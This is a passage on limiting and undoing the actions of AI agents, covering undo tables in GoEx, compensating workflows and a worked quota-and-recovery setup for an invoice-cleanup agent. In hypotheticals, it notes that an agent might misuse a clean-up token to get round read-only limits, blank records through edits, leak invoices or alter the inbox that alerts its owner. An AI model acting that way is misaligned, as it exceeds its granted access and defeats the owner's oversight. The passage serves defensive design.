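The program GoEx keeps a table of calls and the calls that reverse them. If a call isn't in the table, a model writes a reverse call, and GoEx records in the table whether it worked. The model may be wrong once for each new call, which is an acceptable risk for a scratch file but not for a customer's only record. Developers who need certainty can fill in the table by hand and restrict the agent to the calls in it.

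A reverse call may also restore less than it seems to. If an agent deletes Harbour Dental and then creates it again from a saved copy, the new customer may get the identifier `c_412`, while old invoices still refer to `c_88`. For databases, GoEx offers a more reliable method, which is to hold a change open until the user accepts it or returns to the previous state. An agent using someone else's web API rarely has this option.

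Later systems extend the idea to whole workflows. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step and runs them in reverse order if the workflow fails, and STRATUS, which keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate agent to undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several such systems and concludes that once an action has taken effect in a provider's service, all of them depend on what the provider allows. It also warns that returning an agent to an earlier saved state can make it repeat actions, unless the system records which ones have already taken effect. Only 27 of the 435 works examined in *Always-On Agents* (2026) offer any way to roll back.

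No provider can fully undo a sent email or a disclosure of data, because the recipient may already have read it. A payment can be refunded, but the refund is a second payment, and the firm may still lose the fee. The recipient of a bank transfer may also refuse to return the money or may already have spent it.

These actions need limits set beforehand. The owner could have the agent save reminders as drafts, hold every reminder for an hour before sending it, or restrict payments to known suppliers and a daily total. Patil and colleagues suggest coarser limits, such as letting an agent read email but not send it. GoEx itself looks for a service's name in the user's request and supplies only the credential for that service. A request that mentions Slack would not give the agent access to the user's bank account, but the agent could still send the wrong Slack message.

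*NaSh* (2025) proposes that providers describe these differences in the API itself. They would state in each reply whether the client can undo the action, how, and by when. If one action sets off others in several services, the earliest deadline would apply to all of them. `ledger` could then print the provider's deadline instead of a developer's guess.

### A configuration for the invoice tool

The firm needs its agent for two jobs: writing reports and removing duplicate customers. It could use these limits:

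```
reports token     read-only
clean-up token    may read, and delete up to 20 customers a day
                  may not create, edit or empty the bin
recovery          seven full days after each deletion
```

Assume that the accounting service supports all of this and that the firm has 500 customers. On day 1, the agent starts to mistake real customers for duplicates, and it uses its full quota every day until somebody notices.

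If the owner notices on day 2, the agent has deleted at most 2 × 20 = 40 customers, and all of them can still be recovered.

If the owner notices on day 10, the agent has deleted up to 10 × 20 = 200 customers. The recovery period has ended for those deleted on days 1, 2 and 3, so 60 may be permanently lost, and the owner can restore the other 140. In general, if the owner notices on day *n*, and *n* is greater than 7, up to 20 × (*n* − 7) customers may be permanently lost, limited by the total number of customers.

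Neither limit does as well alone:

| Limits | Lost if noticed on day 2 | Lost if noticed on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 |
| Seven-day recovery only | 0 | 500 |
| 20 deletions a day only | 40 | 200 |
| Both | 0 | 60 |
| Reports token only | 0 | 0 |

If deleted records could be recovered but there were no quota, the agent could delete all 500 customers on the first day, and the recovery period for all of them would end before day 10. The quota spreads the deletions out, so most of them are still recent enough to undo when the owner notices.

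The calculation depends on what the server counts as a deletion. If deleting a customer also deletes its invoices, and each customer has 30, losing 60 customers also means losing 1,800 invoices. The quota would be safer if it counted every record removed. The ban on editing matters too, because an agent that could edit might blank all 500 customer records without using any of its 20 deletions.

The agent must also be unable to read the clean-up token while it writes reports, or it could use that token to get around the read-only limit. A proxy could hold both tokens and use the clean-up token only during a clean-up that the owner has started. If the provider offers no limit on deletions, the proxy could enforce one by counting them, provided it has the only copy of the clean-up token. The reports token still leaves a risk, because an agent that can read every invoice can also send the contents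 to someone else.

The main drawback of this arrangement is delay. Removing 300 genuine duplicates would take 15 days, unless the owner raises the quota on the website for an afternoon.

How soon someone notices is the hardest part to control. A daily email from the service listing deleted customers would make the owner more likely to notice on day 2 than on day 10, as long as it goes to an inbox the agent can't change. Once the owner notices, the first step is to revoke the clean-up token, and the next is to restore the oldest recoverable deletions, because on day 10 there is less than a day left to restore the 20 customers deleted on day 4. A separate backup from before day 1 could bring back the 60 customers deleted before then, but not any changes made since the backup.
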